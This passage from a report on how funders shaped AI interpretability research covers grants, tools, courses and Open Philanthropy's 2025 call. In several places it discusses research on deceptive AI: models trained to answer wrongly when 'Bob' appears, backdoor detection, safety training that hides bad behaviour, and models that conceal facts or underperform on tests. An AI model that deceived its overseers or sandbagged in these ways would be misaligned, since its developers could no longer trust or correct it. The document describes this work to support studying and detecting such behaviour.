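Some of Belrose's best-known work is on concept erasure, which tests whether a model actually uses the information that a probe detects. The researcher removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues gave an exact formula for this in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the activations have zero covariance with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a word is a noun, this means that nouns and other words must have the same average activations. The formula is

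r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the original activation and μ is the mean activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that vary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. This changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept, though a nonlinear one may still detect it. Erasure can show that a model relies on a concept, but circuits researchers would also want to know which components compute it and how.

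Belrose also worked on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding correct information inside a model when its answers are wrong or dishonest. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could often still find the right answer. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The trained errors were simple and artificial, so a model that deceived people in pursuit of a goal might be harder to probe.

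Her topics then changed. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose and colleagues, 2024) studied what networks learn first during training. By 2025 she was testing sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they had about 131,000 features each and were trained on part of an 8-billion-parameter model, only 30 per cent of the features matched. The overlap should have been much higher if an autoencoder just listed the features a network uses.

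Open Philanthropy had made the grant because of the risk of catastrophe from AI, but Belrose had become a public critic of common arguments for expecting one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), she and Quintin Pope rejected one of the main reasons for thinking that AI systems will scheme against their developers.

A four-year grant for one person's research makes such changes fairly easy. Belrose could change her methods and her views without first finding a new funder. A researcher with six months of funding has to present the next idea to a funder before trying it, and may choose something the funder already likes. The drawback of a long grant is that the funder has fewer chances to reconsider. The freedom seems to have been useful in this case, since the research included a serious test of a method that many other grantees had adopted.

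### What a model believes about its user

Open Philanthropy gave Wattenberg and Viégas $1 million over two years to study how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves as distinct agents. On Longview Philanthropy's recommendation, the Longtermism Fund gave them another $110,000, mostly for a computing cluster and for hiring graduate students or possibly postdoctoral researchers. According to Giving What We Can, Longview asked other researchers about the two professors' work and met the professors to discuss their plans.

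The professors hoped to build dashboards that would display an AI system's internal model of its user and itself. A developer might then notice deception that was not apparent from the system's answers. Giving What We Can called the project very ambitious and was unsure how feasible it was.

Their group already had a promising result from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The probes were wrong 26.2 per cent of the time on an untrained network and 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained one. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match it, so the network was using the information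 that the probes had found.

Researchers can look for a model's representation of its user in a similar way. For instance, they collect conversations with users of different ages, train a probe to distinguish the age groups, and push the activations in the probe's direction to see whether the replies change. They have to choose the categories beforehand, which Chris Olah's conditions for the 2021 call discouraged. The method does not require them to explain how the model works out the user's age.

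*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a working prototype from the Harvard group. It displays an open model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class during a conversation, and lets the user change them. Participants in a small study liked seeing the estimates, which also helped them notice biased answers. The prototype covers only part of the original plan. A model's beliefs about itself are much harder to label than a user's age, but a developer worried about deception has more need to know them.

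The money funded a research direction the professors had already chosen, and it did not separate them from circuits researchers. Wattenberg had contributed to *Toy Models of Superposition*, led by Anthropic researchers. David Bau, who received money through the 2021 call, co-wrote the Othello paper. Neel Nanda later worked with Wattenberg on a follow-up, which found that the network records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move. When the pieces were labeled that way, a linear probe was enough to read the state of the board from the network.

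### Atticus Geiger and causal abstraction

Geiger and his collaborators use causal abstraction, which starts with a proposed algorithm and tests whether the network behaves as if it were running that algorithm. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it starts by adding the first two. The researcher runs the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6. If the proposal is right, some part of the network holds 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. Copying that part's activations from the second run into the first should make the model answer 9 + 3, or 12. The researcher repeats the swap on many pairs of sums and records how often the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

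Redwood Research's causal scrubbing also swaps activations, but Geiger's method makes a more specific prediction about the resulting answer. The main practical problem is finding the part of the network that represents the intermediate sum. The sum may not have neurons of its own, so Geiger and his colleagues developed a way to search for it automatically among directions in the activations.

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied this search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked the model whether a price fell between two limits. Its behaviour closely matched an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit. Alpaca was much larger than the models in which researchers had usually traced circuits, but the explanation was coarser because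 it identified the variables without showing how the weights compute them.

Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* dates Open Philanthropy's $737,000 grant to September 2024. Open Philanthropy says the grant was for research, open course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentoring programme. Geiger had published on causal abstraction since 2021, so the grant did not create the method, but it could help the method spread by teaching it to newcomers and giving Geiger a group of his own. Good Ventures also gave $743,500 to Christopher Potts at Stanford, one of Geiger's long-standing collaborators, so the two grants put nearly $1.5 million into closely connected groups.

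*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues including Geiger and Potts, compared ways of detecting concepts in language models and steering their output. Sparse autoencoders, the popular alternative, performed worse than simple baselines at both tasks, and prompting was the best way to steer a model. Belrose's work also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, on different grounds. Whatever share of these papers the grants paid for, Open Philanthropy was supporting some of the people best placed to criticise a method it also funded.

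### Leap Labs and the plan to earn its own money

Jessica Rumbelow wanted Leap Labs to develop methods that would work on almost any model. Circuit researchers often study parts specific to one design, such as a transformer's attention heads, so a new design could make some of their work obsolete. In its launch announcement, Leap Labs proposed a "universal interpretability engine" that would take a model, and ideally its training data, and return readable explanations of what the model had learned.

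*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) describes one such method. The program starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts it to make a classifier more confident that the image shows, say, a snowboard. If the finished image consisted mostly of snow, the classifier would probably be relying on the background. The researcher must be able to run the model and calculate how each adjustment affects its answer, but doesn't need to know what any neuron does. Critics of earlier versions had objected that such images activate networks in unnatural ways. Tagade and Rumbelow reported that their images produced internal activations closer to those from real photographs.

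Matthew Gray, who evaluated Leap's grant for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), thought that trends in AI development suggested a need for methods of this kind and that interpretability findings are easy to verify and replicate (Bergal et al.). LTFF and Open Philanthropy together gave Leap $425,000.

Leap's founders expected commercial applications to sustain long-term research, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. A later profile published by AI Conference describes the company as starting with agricultural biology and materials science. Leap chose agriculture partly because it is a large market and an easier way into the pharmaceutical industry, which has similar data. The investment firm Speedinvest lists Leap as a company with at most ten employees that offers automated data exploration tools for scientific research.

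The underlying idea is similar, in that a company can train a network on scientific data and then use interpretability to find out what patterns it has learned. But the customer wants to understand crops or materials, and needs to understand the network only as a means to that end. This may be a good business, but it moved Leap away from the problem its charitable funders cared about most. Income from customers can replace grants, but a research group may then have to work on what those customers need.

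### The theory behind Timaeus

The founders of Timaeus called their approach developmental interpretability. They hoped to study a network during training and detect when it acquires a new way of computing something, which could make the finished structure easier to find.

The approach draws on singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the shape of its loss (a measure of its error) around a given set of weights. Suppose a model has only two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights that keep the loss below a small tolerance ε form a disc with area πε. If the second weight has no effect, the loss is just w₁², and the acceptable weights form a long strip whose area is proportional to √ε. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. The learning coefficient, λ, is the exponent of ε in these areas, so it is 1 for the disc and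 ½ for the strip.

A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, because more combinations of weights produce nearly the same behaviour. Neural networks have many such redundant combinations, so counting their weights greatly overstates their complexity. The theory then compares solutions by their free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. An ideal Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower F. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution wins by about 179 to 445. With 100,000, the complex one wins by about 10,576 to 11,115. As the data increases, accuracy comes to matter more than simplicity, and the learner switches from one solution to the other. The theory calls this switch a phase transition.

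Real networks learn by gradually adjusting their weights, so they may not behave like the ideal learner. In its first progress report, Timaeus listed among its main uncertainties whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models and whether researchers could estimate the theory's quantities at sufficient scale.

### Paying for a six-month test

The first grants for applying the theory to alignment were small. In February 2023 the LTFF gave Liam Carroll $8,000 to spend six weeks writing posts explaining the theory to computer scientists, according to Bergal and colleagues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $20,000 to the organisers of a summit that year. About 40 people attended in person and 140 online, and the research plan for developmental interpretability came out of the meeting.

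Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden then asked for money on Manifund to test the plan for six months. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had first proposed the plan. The four had no other funding but had also applied to SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, another programme financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Donors on Manifund gave $144,650, including one donation of $100,000.

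The founders had expected phase transitions to dominate training, but their results were more mixed than the phrase "major success" in their final report suggests. They found sharp transitions in very small models, including one built to demonstrate superposition, while larger language models developed in stages without such sharp changes. Although the founders' original picture of training was too simple, the learning coefficient was still useful because it could reveal some stages that barely showed in the loss. They did not finish one planned step, which was to sort the weights involved in each transition by role.

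By mid-2024 Timaeus had raised $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* requested another $670,000 to work on safety problems such as detecting backdoors and measuring how easily further training could undo a model's safety training. It also described a refined version of the learning coefficient that measures one part of a model or its behaviour on one kind of data. In a 3-million-parameter language model, this measure showed attention heads taking on different roles during training, with some becoming partly specialised in computer code.

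In the podcast interview *38.2* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland describes using the refined coefficient to find a previously unknown circuit in language models. Developmental interpretability is an alternative to circuit analysis, but researchers can evidently combine the two, using the first to decide where to look and the second to explain what they find there.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI and donated to the second project, wrote that he admired how quickly Timaeus had built a good team. He had not studied its research in depth and could not judge whether singular learning theory would work. He had seen other elegant mathematical approximations of neural networks explain little in practice. If this one failed too, he expected the team to notice and move to something else. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR AI's shared office.

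Gleave credited Timaeus with helping to popularise the study of networks throughout training and said that EleutherAI's interpretability team had begun similar research. A small grant to one group may therefore have influenced another group's work, which a much larger grant was funding. The proposal also cited endorsements from John Wentworth, Daniel Filan and Vanessa Kosoy, all of whom LTFF had funded for other work within the previous few years. A donor who consulted them would have been asking people from the same small community, though they may well have judged the research on its merits.

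Timaeus received only $80,680 of the $670,000. In August 2026 Hoogland reported what had happened to the four proposed projects.

| Proposed project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tests that use a model's internals as well as its answers | Main project unpublished; some ideas went into a paper funded by the UK AI Security Institute |
| Detecting backdoors | Timaeus built no detector; another researcher succeeded with a related method |
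| Why safety training may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | A position paper and continuing research |
| Jailbreaks that use very long prompts | Not attempted; Timaeus studied related questions |

Hoogland attributed the changes partly to the missing money and partly to new priorities. The group had also solved an important technical problem in 2024, when, according to its summary of that year, it extended the main measurements to models with billions of parameters. Grants from the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and SFF kept the group going, and it has since merged into Resolution, which Coefficient Giving also supports.

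Hoogland now also helps others get funding. In mid-2026 he recommended a project by a former Timaeus engineer to the donor JueYan Zhang, who funded it. The engineer wants to give chosen concepts a known place in a model during training, so that researchers don't have to search for them later. Hoogland disclosed that he had employed the engineer, and worried that the work would attract little attention because the engineer lives in Australia, far from the field's main centres.

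### Whether the S-process helped Timaeus

SFF's S-process tends to favour applicants with at least one enthusiastic evaluator, so one would expect it to help a mathematical programme that few people could judge. SFF supported one such programme, Timaeus, in three successive rounds. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus through its own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed.

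The next two announcements separate the choices of individual evaluators from those based on the synthetic average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already used a version of this average in 2024. The table's 2024 figures come from SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Round | Recipient | Total recommended | Part from the synthetic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Timaeus | $343,000 | $0 |
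| 2024 | Apollo Research | $251,000 | $26,000 |
| 2024 | Decode Research | $133,000 | $47,000 |
| 2024 | Simplex | $74,000 | $69,000 |
| 2025 | Timaeus | $276,000 | $1,000 |

The synthetic average accounted for about 9 per cent of all the money in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025. The same shares of Timaeus's awards would have been about $30,000 each year. The actual amounts were almost nothing, which fits the idea that Timaeus depended on a few strong supporters. In 2025 most of Timaeus's money, $195,000, came from the three evaluators on the Freedom Track.

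The figures could also mean that enthusiasts had already given Timaeus most of what it could use. In that case, the synthetic average would have added little, even if the typical evaluator rated Timaeus well. Simplex's award shows that the synthetic average could also lead to funding for unusual mathematical work. Simplex studies whether a network's activations track the probabilities of the hidden states behind the text it reads.

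Good Ventures eventually gave Timaeus $1,557,000, more than the $1.07 million from SFF and Lightspeed across the three rounds. Timaeus did not name Open Philanthropy among its funders in mid-2024, so Open Philanthropy's money probably came after the first results. Manifund's donors and SFF's evaluators seem to have helped most by funding the initial test, which let a larger funder judge the group partly by its results.

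### Other awards from SFF and the LTFF

SFF had no programme for interpretability, but several of its grantees worked on it. Seven Lightspeed awards in the 2023 announcement have "interpretability" in their names. They total $412,600, about 4 per cent of Lightspeed's money. One, for $75,500, went to an applicant listed as Shai, apparently Adam Shai, who co-founded Simplex.

The four 2024 recipients in the table received $801,000, again about 4 per cent of the round. This total includes all of Apollo's award, even though Apollo also tests models for deceptive behaviour. In 2025 Timaeus was the only one of the four on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, and its $276,000 was less than 1 per cent of a much larger round. The other three may not have applied, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluators lost interest. FAR AI and MATS also received money in 2025, as they had in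 the two earlier rounds. The fund plans to announce its next recommendations in autumn 2026.

The LTFF backed other alternatives before sparse autoencoders became popular. In 2022 and early 2023, three awards totalling $223,902 paid people to study modularity, the extent to which networks are divided into separate parts. If networks are modular, researchers could explain them one part at a time. Lucius Bushnaq, who shared two of these awards, later joined Apollo. The LTFF also gave Darryl Wright $150,000 for two projects, one of which was to penalise networks during training for developing polysemantic neurons. Turner's team received $115,411 to change a network's motivations by understanding and controlling what influences its decisions. In the LTFF's report, Habryka called the team's steering work an obvious thing to try and wanted the field to pursue it much more thoroughly.

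## Shared software, courses and computing power

A grant for a study mostly affects the people who carry it out. A grant for a tool can have a wider effect because it can make one kind of experiment easier for everybody. If a free library cuts the programming needed to study attention heads from a month to a day, but doesn't do the same for studying how a model changes during training, a researcher with a six-month stipend has a good reason to choose attention heads. Many others will face the same choice, so a funder may influence their research by paying for only one programmer.

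### What TransformerLens does

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, a free software library for studying language models. Machine learning software is usually meant for training models, and it gives researchers little access to the steps inside a finished one. TransformerLens lets researchers save, change, remove or replace a model's activations while the model runs, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

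Given "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", a sentence like those in Redwood Research's indirect-object experiments, GPT-2 small scores "Bob" above "Alice" as the next word. To measure one attention head's contribution, a researcher first saves the activations from a version in which Bob gives the apple, so that the right answer is "Alice", then runs the original sentence with that head's output replaced by the saved one. If the gap between the two scores falls from 3 points to 1, the head was contributing about 2 points to the right answer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a short loop can test them all. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used several kinds of intervention to find a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

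*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the TransformerLens library as inspired by Garçon, a private tool Anthropic had built for looking inside its models. With TransformerLens, Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic, gave people outside the company a similar tool.

### Paying for maintenance

Software libraries need regular work as new models appear. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) first paid Bryce Meyer to build interpretability tools, according to Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling*. A year later it paid him to maintain TransformerLens (Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* gives the amount). He needed money again in July 2025 and raised $30,000 on Manifund.

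| Award | Meyer's pay | Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, April 2023 | $50,000 | Six months | $100,000 |
| LTFF, April 2024 | $90,000 | One year | $90,000 |
| Manifund, July 2025 | $10,000 for the first stage | Two months | $60,000 |

The three awards total $170,000. A supporter commenting on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library, including some from Meta, Apollo Research and Redwood. That is roughly $340 per repository, excluding the original cost of writing the library. Some repositories may be coursework or abandoned experiments, but few research grants could plausibly have contributed to so many projects.

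Meyer apparently had no long-term funding when he applied, since a bridge grant covers the time until such funding arrives. He also had about half a year without a grant between the LTFF's awards, if they began in the months they are dated. Nanda suggested that he apply to Manifund and paid for the first two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit. The full $30,000 was to last only until the end of 2025. A widely used tool therefore depended on one maintainer with short-term pay, and on its creator noticing that the money was running out.

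Neglecting shared software can damage research. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how an update to HuggingFace's software, which many researchers use to load models, changed the format of some models' outputs and caused silent errors in many interpretability experiments. TransformerLens avoided some of these problems by using its own versions of models, but developers had to rewrite each new type of model by hand, and the copy could differ slightly from the original.

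The bridge money paid for a new version that loads existing models directly. Meyer later reported that a test release could in principle load almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 in the previous version, and that it covered about 90 per cent of the ways people used the old one.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia as a game in which players explained what neurons in GPT-2 small responded to. It relied on a method OpenAI had published for having GPT-4 write such explanations, and on OpenAI's program for scoring them. The first donation Lin received on Manifund was $2,500, and he had another $25,000 from elsewhere.

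Lin abandoned the game after Joseph Bloom, then at MATS, uploaded his sparse autoencoders. The upload added about 295,000 dashboards, each a page describing one feature, typically with examples of text that activates it. Neuronpedia became a research tool, and the LTFF began to fund it. Sparse autoencoders were already attracting attention by then, so the website seems to have followed the method's popularity.

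Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges later worked together as Decode Research. In *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, an application on Manifund, they requested funding for the computing needed to produce 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Google DeepMind could presumably have paid for the computing itself, but the dashboards were useful to outsiders, most of whom could not have generated them.

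Decode also maintains SAELens, a library for working with sparse autoencoders. According to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, after Tigges left, a regrantor asked a researcher named David to apply and paid the full amount requested. The regrantor particularly wanted someone with a research background to work with Lin, and admired David's paper on feature absorption, a known weakness of sparse autoencoders.

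Neuronpedia favours one method, sparse autoencoders, much more directly than TransformerLens does. Researchers can use TransformerLens to trace circuits, collect activations for probes or steer a model. Neuronpedia mainly lets them skip the expensive steps of training an autoencoder and describing its features. Someone with an ordinary laptop can look up a feature in a minute, whereas a new probe still requires examples and some programming. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data can produce largely different features, but a student who finds one set on a website may take it for the model's own list of concepts.

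### Courses

The $30,000 grant to Sincxpress Education, a maker of online courses, paid for a mechanistic interpretability course on the commercial website Udemy and for free videos on YouTube. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy had sought applications for courses on topics relevant to its grantmaking. Because the funder was trying to create teaching material, this grant is more likely to have affected the research agenda than most grants to established researchers. Its effect depends on how many students take the course and how many of them would have learned the subject from free guides anyway.

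Open Philanthropy spent much more on the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment. It gave $223,569 in May 2023 through the company that hosted the programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*. It gave another $318,272 according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)*, and $1,037,061 more according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. The three grants total almost $1.6 million, and the records list further grants.

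ARENA and TransformerLens support each other, though interpretability is only part of what the course teaches. Callum McDougall, who has written material for ARENA, commented on Manifund that TransformerLens had been "invaluable" to its creation. Students who practise with a library will probably use it for their first projects and then have less reason to learn another.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

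Researchers who use TransformerLens still need expensive hardware to run a very large model. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so just loading the model requires at least eleven graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. David Krueger's wider group at Cambridge had about two cards per student.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share models that are already running on a remote cluster. David Bau leads it at Northeastern University. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million in funding for it, more than the twelve Open Philanthropy interpretability grants combined. NSF releases the money in stages and had committed $6,191,643 by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The award runs from May 2024 to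 April 2028 and covers the computing service, a software library and a national training programme.

The library is called NNsight. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it with a small experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researcher wants to see how the model continues the prompt "The truth is the" when three chosen neurons have an activation of 10. NNsight records these instructions on the researcher's computer and sends them to the cluster, which runs the model, changes the three neurons at the right moment and sends back only the results the researcher asked to keep. With the change, the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

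Many people can share one copy of a model because each experiment changes only its own run, whereas Anthropic's Garçon needs a separate copy for each user. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, remote experiments were faster than running the model on a local computing node for models with about 3 billion parameters or more, and users did not have to wait for the model to load.

Remote access matters to university groups because some abilities may appear only in large models, and a circuit found in GPT-2 small may not exist in larger ones. It also leaves the choice of method fairly open, since NNsight works with almost any network written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and researchers can use it for probes, circuits, steering or training. They cannot use it on proprietary models such as Claude unless the owners agree, so company researchers keep an advantage that neither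 NSF nor the charities can remove.

Bau's lab received both public and private money. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy with supporting six of the paper's 20 authors, including Bau, and a Manifund regrant with supporting another. Open Philanthropy was already funding Bau when NSF's award began. Its grants may have helped the group win NSF funding for a much larger project, although Bau was already an established researcher with his own tools.

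### Computing power

Philanthropists have also paid for computers directly. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI could also use (Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*). It later gave $2,587,634 over another three years (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*). Together the two grants equal more than half the total value of the twelve interpretability awards, but neither is designated specifically for interpretability. Steinhardt, who co-wrote the indirect-object paper, also works on other safety topics.

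The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs a larger shared cluster with 256 A100s, powerful Nvidia graphics cards, which are free to use. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists professors from about 15 universities among the users but does not name the donors who pay for the cluster. The machines are in Oracle's cloud, and CAIS keeps copies of popular models such as Llama and Pythia on them so that each group does not have to download its own.

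The cluster supports AI safety research in general, and many of the roughly 50 papers on CAIS's list are about attacks on chatbots or defences against them. Bau co-wrote five of the listed papers, three of them with Yonatan Belinkov, and both men received money from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Another is by McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Nanda and others, so the cluster also helped some researchers who had been supported through mentoring and stipends.

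Most independent researchers had less chance of using the CAIS cluster. According to an earlier CAIS application form, the cluster was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. New outside users now need an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. Independent researchers may get money for computing instead. The LTFF's $45,000 award to Yuxiao Li for interpretability research included $10,000 for computing, according to Longterm Wiki's record of the grant. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, $10,000 buys 5,000 hours, which the CAIS cluster can supply in less than a day. That is plenty for experiments on GPT-2 small, but it limits how many large autoencoders one person can train.

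### Did the tools influence what people studied?

The best available figures come from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who examined 184 papers cited in the *Primer* and recorded the largest open model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. In 2019–2020, the typical newly released open model was 2.7 times the size of the typical model studied, and in 2024 the ratio was 10.3. Much better open models were available by then, so the researchers suspect that engineering difficulties and a lack of computing power partly explain the use of weaker ones.

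This fits the idea that people study what their tools and computers can handle, but the evidence is only suggestive. The survey does not report how many papers used GPT-2 small or TransformerLens. Small models are also cheaper to run and easier to understand, and researchers who choose a familiar one can build on earlier results. Redwood taught participants in its 2022 programme to use its own software, and most still worked on GPT-2 small. Even Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the speed of their new platform with sentences from the indirect-object task.

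The new version of TransformerLens could provide a better test. If its users soon move to the larger and more varied models it makes easy to load, while users of other software do not, the old version probably limited their choice of models. If most stay with GPT-2 small, cost and habit are more likely reasons.

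## The calls of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on its 2025 call for technical safety research, more than twice what it had awarded through the 2021 call. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences opened a smaller programme for interpretability alone. By then, free tools had made it fairly easy to examine a model's internals, and both funders wanted to know whether this was useful for tasks such as detecting when a model is lying. Open Philanthropy also told applicants to check whether a simpler method would work as well.

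### How the 2025 call worked

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas in five groups. The largest group, with seven areas, was model transparency. Three others covered adversarial testing, sophisticated misbehaviour such as pretending to be aligned, and theoretical reasons for trusting a model, and the fifth held two areas that fitted nowhere else. Open Philanthropy staff expected to spend $40 million within five months and had much more available if enough good applications arrived by 15 April.

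Applying was much easier than in 2021, when applicants had to write two to five pages. The first step was now a 300-word expression of interest, and staff hoped to answer within two weeks. They then asked promising applicants for a research plan and a budget. For a small grant, a short video call might be enough for staff to decide. Awards would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research institute.

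Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand, so it encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. Staff originally aimed to decide within about two months of an application. According to a later version of the page, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the two months started from the full proposal instead, and staff kept the form open until 15 July, mainly for applicants they had asked to revise and resubmit.

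Staff consulted technical advisers when choosing the areas, and acknowledged that the list was biased towards subjects their grant evaluators knew. Some of those evaluators had a background in interpretability. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* names Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau as programme officers on the team. Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, and Nadeau had studied robustness and interpretability and co-written Redwood Research's 2022 invitation to REMIX. In 2021 the funder had needed Chris Olah, a company researcher, to write its text on interpretability.

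A separate guide by Open Philanthropy (2025) describes each area in detail and links to earlier research that applicants could build on. It cites Mendel's own work on how features are arranged inside a model and papers by people the funder had already supported, including Yonatan Belinkov, Atticus Geiger and the founders of Timaeus. Future calls may draw on a wider range of opinion, because the team now takes on MATS fellows, who may draft a section of a call after reviewing the literature and consulting many outside researchers.

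### The areas that concern model internals

Open Philanthropy put a star beside its favourite areas and a dagger beside those where it would be hard to persuade. Nine of the 21 areas concern model internals or the theory behind them. In the table, "white-box" methods use a model's weights or activations, while "black-box" methods use only its inputs and outputs.

| Area | Priority | What applicants could study | Main condition or preference |
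|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favourite | Practical tasks that a model's internals might help with | Compare with the strongest black-box methods |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Favourite | The probability of outputs too rare to find by testing | Preferably cases that sampling can check |
| Activation monitoring | Normal | Probes that catch bad actions as they happen | Compare with strong alternatives |
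| Finding feature representations | Normal | Better ways to find features than sparse autoencoders | State which weakness the project tackles |
| Toy models | Normal | Small networks that help explain large ones | Choose a network or puzzle that will teach something new |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Normal | Standard tests for comparing methods | Preferably realistic networks and algorithms |
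| Externalising reasoning | Normal | Small models that do more of their reasoning in writing | Go further than companies already have reason to |
| Theory of inductive biases | Normal | Which solutions training tends to produce, and why | Preferably questions that experiments alone can't settle |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | New designs that are easier to interpret | Eventually build a working language model |

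Staff starred eight of the 21 areas, including four of the five in the adversarial group but only two of these nine. Some of the starred research uses model internals for another purpose. In latent adversarial training, for example, developers look for hidden activations that would make a model misbehave and train it to behave well despite them, without having to find a prompt that produces those activations. The call therefore included plenty of interpretability work, though staff were keener on stress-testing models.

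Open Philanthropy staff thought that interpretability had so far had limited practical use and had seldom beaten black-box methods. For example, Durmus and colleagues had tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder, and found that this worked no better than writing a good prompt. Staff wanted applicants to look for tasks where using a model's internals might work better, such as when a model continues to conceal something after its user has explicitly asked about it, or deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. They expected current techniques to fail on many such projects and were willing to fund research into why.

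The other starred area deals with a problem that ordinary testing can't solve. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses. A developer who tries a million prompts has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it, yet a popular product could reach a billion uses quickly. Activation extrapolation tries to estimate such a probability from inside the model. In a simplified case, researchers might find that the disaster happens whenever some internal score exceeds 6, and that on ordinary prompts the score follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

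P(score > 6) ≈ 0.000000001

or one in a billion, and nobody has had to observe the disaster. The weak point is the assumption that the bell curve still holds so far from its centre, where there are no data.

Wu and Hilton had compared this approach with importance sampling, a black-box method that tries the prompts most likely to cause bad behaviour and then corrects for how unusual they are. Importance sampling gave better estimates. Open Philanthropy still preferred to fund work on extrapolation, because some behaviours may be so rare that importance sampling never finds an example. It wanted researchers to begin with events common enough to count, so they could check their estimates against the true rate.

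### Moving beyond sparse autoencoders

By 2025, sparse autoencoders were the most widely studied way of finding features. Open Philanthropy called them a significant breakthrough but wanted applicants to look for something different. The method assumes that each feature is inactive most of the time, which may be false for some features. A language model has to represent each word's position, for instance, so information about position is always present. An autoencoder trained to keep most features inactive may capture it badly. Autoencoders may also split one general feature into many narrow ones, or miss features that don't correspond to a single direction in the activations.

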